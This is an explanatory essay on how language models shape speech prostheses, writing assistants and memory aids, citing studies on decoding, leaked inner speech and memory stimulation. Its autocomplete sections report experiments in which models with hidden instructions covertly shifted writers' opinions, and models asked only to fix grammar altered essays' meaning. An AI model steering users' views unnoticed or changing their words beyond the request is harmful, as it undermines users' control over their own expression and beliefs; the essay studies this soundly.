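Engineers try several weights and keep the one that gives the fewest wrong words. Some scale down the signal's score instead of weighting the prior, which has the same effect. *ALIGN* (2026) multiplies the logarithm of the signal's score by 0.8, equivalent to a *w* of 1.25. The published decoder for the home user multiplies it by 0.3, equivalent to a *w* of about 3.3. A network's scores are not true probabilities and are often overconfident. Part of the weight only corrects for that, so a *w* of 3.3 doesn't mean that the prior counts three times as much as the signal from his brain.

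How the weights are set still matters a good deal. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (Cinà, 2026) tested several language models on 978 sentences that the same man had attempted. Without a large language model to rescore the candidates, the decoder got 8.1% of words wrong. Adding the usual model at the published weight reduced this to 7.8%, and adjusting the weights reduced it to 7.2%. Differences this small are uncertain with a single participant, but the adjustment seems to have helped at least as much as the extra model. No weight could recover what the man had attempted in about 11% of the sentences in the full set of recordings, because it was not among the decoder's 100 candidates.

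Cinà's instructions to some of the models also show how easily fluency can be substituted for intention. The models were told that exactly one candidate was what the person meant, then asked for "the most fluent, natural English sentence". Cinà acknowledges that this wording could favour fluency over correctness, and people who are tired, joking or quoting someone else don't always choose the most natural sentence. When the true sentence and the most fluent one differed, the most accurate model chose the true one more often, which is reassuring, though Cinà tried only one wording.

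### Why correction usually helps, and what it hides

Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, compare this use of a language model to autocorrect. They accept that the model may shift a message towards the patterns of other people's language. But without the model, the user would get a less accurate transcription rather than a purer version of the message. They argue that as long as the model reduces errors, it brings the output closer to what the user was trying to express, and that protecting the user's control does not necessarily require limiting the model.

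This is persuasive as a claim about averages, but it is less reassuring about the errors that remain. A language model tends to make them readable, so the listener doesn't get the warning that a garbled sentence would give. One sentence the home user rated incorrect was "we were to understand or figure out in that moment", which is slightly awkward, but a listener might well accept it. He rated another, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", mostly correct, so at least one word was wrong, but nobody else could be sure which.

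Mistakes like these are fairly common outside the laboratory. Of the 183,060 sentences he produced in everyday use, 53% were entirely right without correction, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right. Part of the gap between these figures and his test results arises because a sentence is entirely right only if every word is. In tests of silent mouthing, 96.5% of words were right. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors struck words at random, roughly two sentences in three would be perfect. Fatigue, speed and topic also affected his accuracy. A prior built from web pages might fit test sentences better than the sentences he used for jokes and work, but the study didn't isolate that effect.

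Engineers might hope to have the device flag doubtful sentences for the user to check. Zhang and Liu found a problem with this, although they worked with recordings made outside the head, not with implant users. Their program had to identify which of 1,464 audio segments matched a recording. Adding a prior based on the preceding context raised its accuracy from 44% to 59%. They measured confidence by the gap between the two highest scores and compared the errors that the prior had fixed with those it had left:

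- When the right segment had started in second or third place, a fixed error showed the larger gap in 70% of comparisons.
- When it had started between 21st and 50th, this happened in only 39% of comparisons, so a large gap was more a sign of a remaining mistake.

The prior can put a wrong answer far ahead of the other candidates while the right answer still ranks low. In nearly half of the remaining errors, the right answer had started below 20th place. A device that asked its user to check only low-confidence sentences could miss many of these errors.

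The home user's strictness is therefore an important safeguard. It also helps keep errors out of the training data, because the system retrains its neural network on sentences he has marked as correct. If he began to accept sentences that were only nearly right, the network would learn to associate the brain activity behind one sentence with the words of another.

### Words that nobody meant to say

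Attempting to speak is tiring for someone with paralysis. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether people could just imagine speaking instead. In four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, including the man with the home system, they found that an imagined word produces much the same pattern of activity as an attempted one, but weaker.

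Three of the four participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was between 26% and 54% in tests of only 15 to 29 sentences. This is much worse than the best results for attempted speech. The participants still preferred imagining, because it took less effort and looked more natural.

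The similarity between imagined and attempted speech also creates a risk, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up imagined sentences better than chance. Kunz and colleagues therefore looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a grid, which people often do by saying the numbers in their heads. An ordinary language model would favour "four" after "three" whatever the person was thinking, so the researchers used one that treated each number independently. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during the count, so the order came from the participants' brains, not the model.

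In 2023 Sankaran and colleagues thought it very unlikely that private thoughts would show up in the brain areas that control the speech muscles. The counting result suggests that some do. But when participants thought about a favourite film quotation or their morning routine, the output was mostly gibberish.

Kunz and colleagues tested a passphrase as protection for private thoughts. The decoder displayed nothing until the user thought "chittychittybangbang", which few people think by accident. One participant imagined 40 sentences, each once with the passphrase and once without, and the device responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). This result also depended on the language model's prior, which treated a sentence as equally likely to begin with the passphrase or without it, as was true in the test. At home, people think much more than they want to broadcast, so those odds would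 be wrong, and even a small error rate could reveal a private thought over a whole day. The researchers also trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat imagined speech as silence. This worked on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it live.

A speech prosthesis can decode a person's words perfectly and still fail them, for example by displaying a passing thought they didn't intend to say.

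### From correcting to completing

A program that corrects chooses between readings of what the user has already produced, while one that completes adds words the user has not produced. Sankaran and colleagues treat completion as a separate case because it increases speed but not necessarily accuracy, and they want users to decide how to balance the two.

Completion is attractive because typing with brain signals can be very slow. In one common kind of speller, the user wears a cap of electrodes and watches a grid of letters. Groups of letters flash in turn, and the user's brain responds when the letter they want lights up. *Towards Predictive Communication* (Carìa, 2025) describes an older speller that took nearly three and a half minutes per word, or about half that with word prediction.

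Newer language models have taken this much further. In *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2026) simulated typing with brain recordings from 78 healthy volunteers. Offering up to six suggested words made typing up to 45% faster, or up to 75% faster when the decoder had learned only from other people's recordings. The best models came within about 5% of the speed that perfect word prediction would allow in that design, so a better language model could add little more by suggesting single words. To make typing much faster, designers will have to decode brain signals more accurately or offer longer stretches of text, up to whole replies.

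How faithfully a completion expresses what a person meant depends less on how much text the model adds than on whether the person has something to compare it with. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* reports a test of SpeakFaster with two men with ALS who type with their eyes. The user can enter just the first letter of each word, and a language model expands the letters into a list of possible phrases. For example, "w i t m" could become "what is the matter" or "when is the meeting". The model supplies most of the letters, but the user had a sentence in mind before typing the initials and can see at once whether it is on the list.

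### The bouquet of carrots

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. His implant lets him move a computer cursor by imagining movements, but it doesn't decode speech. He has used the chatbot Grok to draft replies on the social network X. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* recounts the case, which MIT Technology Review reported in May 2025. One reply to another user said Smith was "typing this straight from my brain", but he had given Grok some text and asked it to write full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told the magazine.

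Politicians could say much the same of their speechwriters, and Smith was open about it when asked. A less familiar case arose when a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses. Smith chose one of the replies on offer, which told the friend, in Smith's own synthetic voice, to get her a bouquet of carrots. Afterwards he called it "a creative and funny idea," as one might say of someone else's joke.

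No decoding error occurred here. As far as the report shows, Smith had not been about to mention carrots, and he might have been just as happy with a horseshoe necklace if the options had included one. His friend learned that Smith liked the idea, but might have wrongly assumed that Smith had thought of it. This hardly matters for a present, but it would matter more if the friend had asked whether Smith was frightened, or what he thought of the girlfriend.

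Smith gained speed in return. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told the magazine that there is "a trade-off between speed and accuracy" and that combining an implant with AI can make communication much faster. A joke that takes several minutes to type may arrive after the conversation has moved on. Tangermann also points out that Elon Musk controls Neuralink, Grok's developer and X, and asks whether he could influence Smith's answers. The article gives no evidence that he has, but whoever builds the model decides which replies it offers.

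Smith has said he would like a model trained on his own past writing. In *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) discuss interviews in which potential users of speech implants also said they wanted a language model to let them communicate in familiar ways they valued. Some worried that it might "reveal too much". A personal model would be much better than one trained on strangers' web pages, and would probably make fewer mistakes with the unusual things a particular person often says. But its suggestions would sound more like the user, so it would be harder to notice when an idea had come from the model. It could also hold people to opinions and habits they have since left behind.

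### Control and ownership

Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish control over whether anything is spoken, control over how the words take shape, and the power to stop them partway. Someone in a brain-controlled wheelchair may not care which route it takes across a room, but speakers usually care which words they use, because that choice is much of what they are expressing. Maslen and Rainey conclude that designers should give up some efficiency to preserve users' control over wording.

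Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024) weigh expression differently in *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*. They suggest that accuracy and transparency may matter most for practical messages, such as requests for care, while speed and fluency may matter more for opinions and emotions. Each view fits some conversations, since banter needs speed but one wrong word can spoil an apology. The same person may want speed and accuracy at different times in an afternoon, which supports Sankaran and colleagues' recommendation that users be able to change the setting themselves.

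Maslen and Rainey point out that people often start to speak with only a "hazy" intention, such as to agree or to object, and find the words on the way, so there may be no intended wording to protect. They ask whether the user *owns* the result, rather than whether it matches words she already had in mind. On their account, a user owns a sentence if, on reflection and knowing that the device helped to shape it, she would endorse it as fitting her values, desires and beliefs. If it doesn't fit them, she must be able to give other reasons for endorsing it.

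By this standard, Smith probably owns the words about carrots. That seems sensible, since people also adopt one another's phrases and say "you took the words out of my mouth". Ownership is different from responsibility. Maslen and Rainey hold that if a user knew her device could make a certain kind of error, and such an error produces an insult, she may be responsible for letting the device speak without being to blame for the content.

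But ownership is too easy to achieve to serve as the alignment target. A person might, on reflection, endorse any of several different replies, so her endorsement doesn't show that the device chose well. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user accepting a slightly wrong prediction by saying "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!", and they think predictions could influence how users see themselves in this way. Maslen and Rainey similarly worry that, because people partly discover what they think by hearing themselves talk, the user of a prosthesis may hear the device's contribution as her own.

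Courts have already had to decide how to treat testimony given in prepared words. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* (Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues, 2022) describes a sexual assault trial in which the complainant, a woman with cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities, testified through a device that spoke words and phrases when she touched the screen. The trial court excluded statements stored in the device beforehand but allowed her answers to yes-or-no questions, and it convicted the defendant. The appeal court upheld the conviction, holding that using the device was not hearsay because she was present and could answer questions directly with the words she wanted.

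A brain decoder would be harder to assess, since nobody can watch the user choose each word. Chandler and colleagues fear that predictive algorithms could make it more like facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's arm as the person points to letters. Critics believe that helpers influence the messages, and the technique has led to unreliable accusations of abuse. Chandler and colleagues suggest that the user could endorse or reject each decoded sentence with a separate brain signal.

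### Testing "say what the user meant"

The most natural goal for a speech prosthesis is to say what the user meant. This standard is clear and demanding when the user already has a sentence in mind, because the output is either right or wrong and the user knows which. Engineers can then reduce errors by adjusting the weight given to the model's predictions. By the same standard, a leaked thought is a failure, because the user did not mean to say it. The main difficulties are practical. Users need time and a reliable way to make corrections, but a device that speaks aloud while they are still attempting the sentence gives them little time or means to do so.

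The target gives less guidance when the intention is hazy. Suppose a woman wants to turn down an invitation kindly but has not yet found the words. "See you at eight" would be wrong. "I'm worn out, but thank you" and "Another time, I'd love to" would both do what she intended, but only the second invites her friend to ask again, and she may not have decided whether she wants that. If the device displays just one of these replies and she accepts it, its selection has in effect determined whether she invites her friend to ask again.

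When a person has no answer in mind, the device has no intention to report until its menu of options appears, and the menu then helps form that intention. A modest remedy would be for the device to prompt the user for a few words of their own before showing any options, so that they have something to compare the options with.

Chandler and colleagues' endorsement signal would work well for a sentence the user had already formed, but for a reply chosen from a menu, the signal would confirm only that the user accepted the reply. This could matter a great deal if a patient who communicates through an implant chose "I want to stop treatment" from a list of suggestions. Her doctors would learn more by asking her to spell out her answer before she saw any list, even if that took a long time, or by offering her the opposite reply on another day to see whether she accepted that too.

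## How text suggestions change what people write and believe

Few people communicate through implants, so it is hard to test whether a menu of replies can form a user's intention. A similar test is much easier with ordinary writing software, because researchers can show suggestions to hundreds of people, withhold them from hundreds of others, and compare what the two groups write and think afterwards. In the main experiments so far, slanted suggestions have shifted both people's writing and their opinions, and most writers have not noticed.

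### From a pause to a sentence

The tool that Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* resembles the autocomplete in Gmail:

1. The writer stops typing for three-quarters of a second.
2. The program sends the text so far to a language model, along with instructions that the writer cannot see.
3. About a second and a half after the writer paused, grey text begins to appear at the cursor, letter by letter, as if someone were typing it. It continues for at least two sentences.
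4. The writer can press the tab key to accept the text word by word, ask for a different suggestion, or ignore it and type on. Accepted words can be edited like any others.

Without other instructions, a language model tends to continue a text in the direction its writer has taken. Jakesch and colleagues wanted a tool with a fixed opinion, so they gave the model hidden instructions to explain why social media is good for society or, for other participants, why it is bad. They had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Otherwise, when a writer argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions began to follow the writer's view.

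### The first result

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, a third used a tool whose suggestions favoured social media, and a third used one whose suggestions criticised it. Another 500 people judged which opinion each sentence expressed. Writers with the favourable tool were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical tool had an equally large effect in the other direction.

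The effect was larger among participants who finished within 160 seconds, perhaps because paid participants in a hurry accepted whatever appeared. But it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable tool said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average difference across all the answers was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is small by the usual conventions and less than half the size of the effect on the essays.

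Only 10% of writers called the suggestions unbalanced when they matched the writer's opinion, compared with 30% when they contradicted it. One important gap in the experiment is that Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, because people might have felt bound by their first answer. They asked participants afterwards what they had thought before the task, and the tool had slightly shifted even those recollections.

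### Half a point on a five-point scale

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues filled that gap with two further experiments, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. One group wrote alone. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without suggestions.

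Afterwards, people who had used the tool were on average nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. A shift of that size would result if almost half of them moved one full point, for example from "not sure" one step towards yes.

About 30% of the tool's users accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted towards its position too. They chose not to accept any, so they may have differed from the other writers from the start. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the tool accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably began further from the tool's position than the average writer, which makes their shift harder to attribute to self-selection.

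The tool also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. This doesn't prove that writing with the tool made the difference. People can skim a list once and forget it, while the tool's suggestions reappear at the cursor whenever they pause and fit the sentence they are writing.

For the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from the more advanced GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional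 ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The attitudes of people who saw suggestions moved towards the positions the tool favoured, while those of people who wrote alone did not change, so neither the passage of time nor writing an essay can explain the shift.

Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that the tool had influenced them.

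### Why a warning may not help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the tool's influence once they knew about it. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task that the tool was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from that party, and it reduced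 the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. People who read it wrote more and argued back more.

The difference may arise partly because telling people that a chatbot favours the other party gives them a motive to resist, which a plainer warning may not. Science News compares the autocomplete warning to the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It is also easier to object in a conversation, where people can reply, whereas an essay writer who doubts a suggestion has nobody to argue with. Even the stronger warning left nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's effect in place, and the arguments it weakened were ones that most economists accept. An effective warning may therefore keep people from learning as well as protect them from manipulation.

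### How a suggestion gets into an essay

Bhat and colleagues tried to explain how suggestions change what people write and believe, using their interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. The sessions come from the 2023 experiment, so they can help explain its result but can't independently confirm it.

Bhat and colleagues call the first step in this process attention capture. A suggestion appears while the writer is still working out what to say, and the writer stops to read it. On average, people with a tool took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. If the tool had been running for the people who wrote alone, their ordinary pauses would have brought up suggestions for only 72 seconds. The researchers infer that writers with a tool spent at least the remaining 40 seconds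 or so judging its suggestions.

Writers judged suggestions mainly by whether they agreed with them, and often not very strictly. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another read the suggestions in full for the first four sentences, then came to trust the tool and began pressing tab without reading them to the end.

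Writers usually edited the suggestions they accepted to sound more like themselves. They shortened them, changed words or added their own experiences, but tended to keep the main idea. One writer deleted "overall" from a sentence saying that social media was good for society overall, because they were not sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit made the claim less sweeping, but the essay still started from the tool's idea. Suggestions could also influence what people wrote when they rejected them. One writer, annoyed by the tool that favoured social media, began to argue against its points and so wrote about topics it had raised.

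To measure this, Bhat and colleagues sorted the essays and suggestions into 20 topics, such as loneliness or news, and compared the topics people saw in the suggestions with the topics they wrote about.

| Measure | Whole essay | Writer's own words only |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words on a topic per suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
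| Rise in a topic's share of the text per percentage point of its share of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |

The last column suggests that the effect went beyond the sentences people accepted. But these figures are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way, because a language model continues what a writer has begun. Someone who starts on loneliness is likely to see more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Compared with people writing alone, those with the critical tool gave more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable tool gave more to global connections and to friends and family. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics.

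Timing probably matters as well. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people try an AI editor that proposed changes and comments. Suggestions that appeared while people were still writing made them feel more efficient, but also distracted them and influenced what they wrote. Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or the argument could appear less often, in a sidebar. As a simpler safeguard, Naaman asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

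### Feeling in control and being satisfied

The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control, sometimes even after noticing a change. One recognised that the essay had moved away from their original neutral position but was comfortable with it, saying, "I have my free will, I hope." Another said they had not been influenced, because they had turned down some suggestions. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) reports similar reasoning from users of a different writing assistant, most of whom felt the text was theirs because they could write for themselves and choose what to use.

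These people were right that they could accept or reject each idea, but the tool determined which ideas they saw. Feeling in control is therefore weak evidence that a tool hasn't changed someone's opinions.

Users can also be satisfied with writing that sounds less like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and rated their essays much as the people without a chatbot did. The heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as the others. Their essays were also 68.9% more likely to take no side, although nobody had told the chatbot to be neutral.

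People chose how much to use the chatbot. Those with no strong view about money may have been more willing to hand over the writing, and would have written a neutral essay anyway. A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had three language models revise each essay following a human expert's comments, then compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students' changes were fairly small and went in different directions. The models changed the meaning more, and mostly in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

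One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to fix the grammar kept the conclusion but reversed the reason for it, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. These were small models, and better ones may follow such an instruction more faithfully. But a busy writer could easily miss a change like this in a fluent sentence, and a satisfaction rating wouldn't reveal it.

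### Why writing might change a mind

Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the change in attitudes. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying one thing and believing another. People who have just praised standardized tests may adjust their opinion to match the essay. The second is self-perception, the theory that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. A writer with no firm view would read their essay and conclude that they favour testing. The third is biased scanning, in which writing in favour of tests brings the arguments for them to mind, and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when people answer the survey.

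All three imply that writing can itself be persuasive. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) gives some support for this. Among people who wrote from the side they opposed, it counted about 68% as having an improved stance immediately afterwards and 46% at a later follow-up. The later figure was about 14% for people who wrote from their own side, but the writing groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the gap.

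Even people who accepted none of the tool's words could have changed their minds in any of these ways, if the suggestions made their own writing more one-sided. The failure of the warnings seems to fit biased scanning best. People who learn that the tool was biased have an excuse for what they wrote, which should ease any dissonance and give them less reason to infer their opinion from the essay. But learning about the bias does not make them think of the arguments they never considered. This is only a slight reason to prefer biased scanning, because people who believe they chose every word may not think they need an excuse.

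Williams-Ceci acknowledges that the experiments were not designed to tell these mechanisms apart. Researchers could ask half the participants to list arguments against the tool's position before taking the survey. If that removed much of the shift, biased scanning would be the most likely cause, and a tool might do less harm by showing opposing arguments than by warning about its bias.

### From one essay to everyday use

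These results may not fully apply to everyday writing, because the participants were online volunteers writing about an assigned topic, and the researchers deliberately slanted the tools and measured attitudes only shortly afterwards. Studies of chatbots have followed people for longer, and the effects usually shrink. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI system moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first, but only 1.9 points remained after a median of ten months.

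Ordinary use may also provide few chances to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had one openly persuasive conversation.

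One reason is that 40% of the people with the slanted chatbot never encountered its argument. But people whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument encountered it more often and were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained discussion. People with the slanted chatbot also rated the service as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were less willing to keep using it.

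Unlike a chatbot, autocomplete adds to whatever a person is already writing. But most people don't often write about the death penalty, and only 0.04% of the conversations on Velez and colleagues' service concerned abortion. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That may be true, but the autocomplete experiments did not test whether a slanted tool would reach and persuade that many people in ordinary use.

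Velez and colleagues also tested what happens when the topic does come up. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was either balanced or favourable to social media. A single session with the favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the effect in Jakesch and colleagues' survey on the same subject, and 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later.

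Text suggestions may have many more chances to influence how people feel about their private lives than about politics, because people write about their families, colleagues and moods every day. A tool could regularly make those messages a little warmer or more resigned, but none of these experiments tested whether that would change how the people writing them felt.

### Could a suggestion be neutral?

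Suggestions can favour one side even without a hidden instruction. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined how six language models helped users write about 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Even when the request was neutral, the models often took a consistent position. GPT did so on 84 issues, though its position was usually neutral or mixed. Grok's texts mostly favoured the proposal on 50 issues, and texts from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did so on 38. No model's texts mostly opposed the proposal on any issue.

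Being in favour here meant agreeing with the proposal as worded, whether it came from the left or the right, so the wording of a question might affect which side the help favours. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found a related pattern in texts by 11 models on 14 political topics. In all 16 languages tested, the texts contained more hedging when they argued against something than when they argued for it.

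Designers could try to correct such patterns, but balanced text can still influence people. Suppose a woman is sure that money does not bring happiness. A suggestion that weighs both sides would pull her essay away from what she thinks, as may have happened to some of the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment. A suggestion that agreed with her would not change her conclusion but might make her more certain of it. If she had no opinion yet, that suggestion might give her one. No single suggestion would leave her unaffected in all these cases. Offering one for each side would be fairer, but reading them might still keep her from thinking of something that neither contained.

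Completions that add no content, such as the rest of a half-typed word, are the closest to neutral. When suggestions do add content, a designer can reduce their influence by suggesting less or by waiting until the writer has committed to a point, but probably cannot remove it.

### Influence and learning

People would not always want designers to remove this influence. One writer in Bhat and colleagues' study said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, and was glad of the help. People usually call it learning when they get ideas in the same way from books and teachers.

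Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, show how similar good and bad influence can be. In one experiment, people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but the first participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged the faces and saw the network's answer after giving their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's were "sad" about half the time at first, but this rose gradually to 61% by the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

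In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Practice with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Practice with an algorithm that overestimated the percentage made their estimates too high. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

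Researchers can separate learning from bias in judgments about dots because they know the right answer. They don't know the right answer on the death penalty, so they would need another test. One possible test is whether people still hold a belief after hearing how they came to it. By that test, the participants whom Williams-Ceci and colleagues told about the bias had learned from the tool, since their attitudes stayed where the tool had moved them. But this test seems too generous, because people who don't think a tool affected them have no reason to reconsider.

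A better test is whether the suggestions would have been different if the facts had been different. A good teacher who discovered that standardized tests predicted nothing would change the lesson. The tool in the first *Science Advances* experiment had instructions to favour testing and would have done so whatever the evidence showed. Such a tool can mislead people using only true sentences, by leaving out evidence against its conclusion. The writer who accepted critical suggestions because they weren't wrong had checked each one for truth, but could not check what the tool had left out. ChatGPT's arguments in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were closer to teaching. Their conclusion was also fixed in advance, but the researchers had chosen it because most economists thought the evidence supported it.

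This test is little help with matters of taste, such as whether to end a message with "Best" or "Warmly". For these, a designer can only compare what people write with the tool and what they would have written without it. To do that, a company would have to withhold suggestions from a random group of users for several months and see whether their writing came to differ from everyone else's. Switching suggestions off for only some of a person's messages would not be enough, because habits picked up from the tool would carry over into the unassisted ones.

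## How memory aids change what a person remembers

People who use a writing tool can't run a controlled experiment on themselves, so to tell whether they have changed, they must remember what they used to write, think or want. Some embedded systems now also help them remember.

Some memory aids select what to record, some strengthen a memory in the brain as it forms, and some find a record later and present it, often reworded or partly reconstructed.

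Choosing what to record matters most when nothing else preserves the moment. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) notes that phone cameras can already remove unwanted elements as they take a picture, or combine the best parts of several shots. If a camera merges four pictures of a birthday so that everybody is smiling, and keeps only the result, the photograph won't show that the grandmother was close to tears. Her family may remember for a while, but they will see her smiling whenever they look at the photograph.

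Strengthening a memory in the brain leaves no record to inspect. If it works, the person just remembers.

A memory aid that presents a stored record can still change what a person remembers, even though the original exists. People rebuild a memory from partial traces each time they recall it, and what they have heard since can get into it. *Visual memory*, a 2026 review, describes a classic experiment in which people watched films of car crashes and then estimated the cars' speed. Their average estimate was 32 miles per hour when the question used the word "contacted" and 41 when it used "smashed". The wording of an aid's answers about the past could have a similar effect.

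### A prosthesis for the hippocampus

The hippocampus is a part of the brain involved in making new memories. Within it, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1, which passes them on to other regions. A hippocampal prosthesis records from neurons in this circuit and stimulates it, with the eventual aim of bypassing damaged tissue. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, reported the first successful use in people. It worked like this:

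1. Patients with epilepsy already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could find where their seizures began. The researchers recorded individual neurons while the patients saw a simple image, waited through a blank screen and picked the image out of four or five.
2. Using recordings from correct answers, the researchers fitted a model that predicted the firing of CA1 neurons from the firing of CA3 neurons.
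3. In later trials, the model predicted the CA1 pattern that should accompany successful encoding, and the device delivered pulses in that pattern to the same CA1 locations while the patient was looking at the image.

Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that eight patients' performance on the task rose 37% over baseline. In a second test, they had to recognise distinctive photographs up to 75 minutes after seeing them, and performance rose 35%. These are relative gains, so someone who used to recognise 50 photographs in 100 would now recognise about 68. Pulses in a random pattern left performance the same or made it worse, which suggests that the pattern mattered and not just the current.

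Hampson said that the team could "write in" a patient's own code for memory. The model worked from the activity of the patient's neurons at that moment and had no information about what any picture showed, so the patient still supplied the content of the memory.

### Choosing which memories to strengthen

The same group later tried a more selective method in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic … of stimulus features and categories* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024). They worked with 14 epilepsy patients and five categories of picture: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, they looked for the firing pattern that went with each category, removed what the categories had in common, and stored the rest as a fixed four-second pattern.

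In a later session, as each picture appeared, the device delivered the matching pattern, a pattern from the wrong category, or nothing. Fifteen to 75 minutes later, the patients rated how familiar the pictures looked. Roeder and colleagues compared stimulated and unstimulated trials in 67 combinations of patient and category.

| Pattern played | Memory significantly better | Memory significantly worse | No significant change |
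|---|---|---|---|
| Matching category | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Wrong category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

This is weak evidence that the patterns strengthened particular memories. Each comparison included only about six or seven trials with the matching pattern, and about three in 67 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The wrong patterns also sometimes helped, and Roeder and colleagues infer that the patterns were less specific than intended. The scoring rule did not penalise patients for finding a new picture just as familiar as the old one, so the study provides little evidence about whether stimulation can also create false familiarity.

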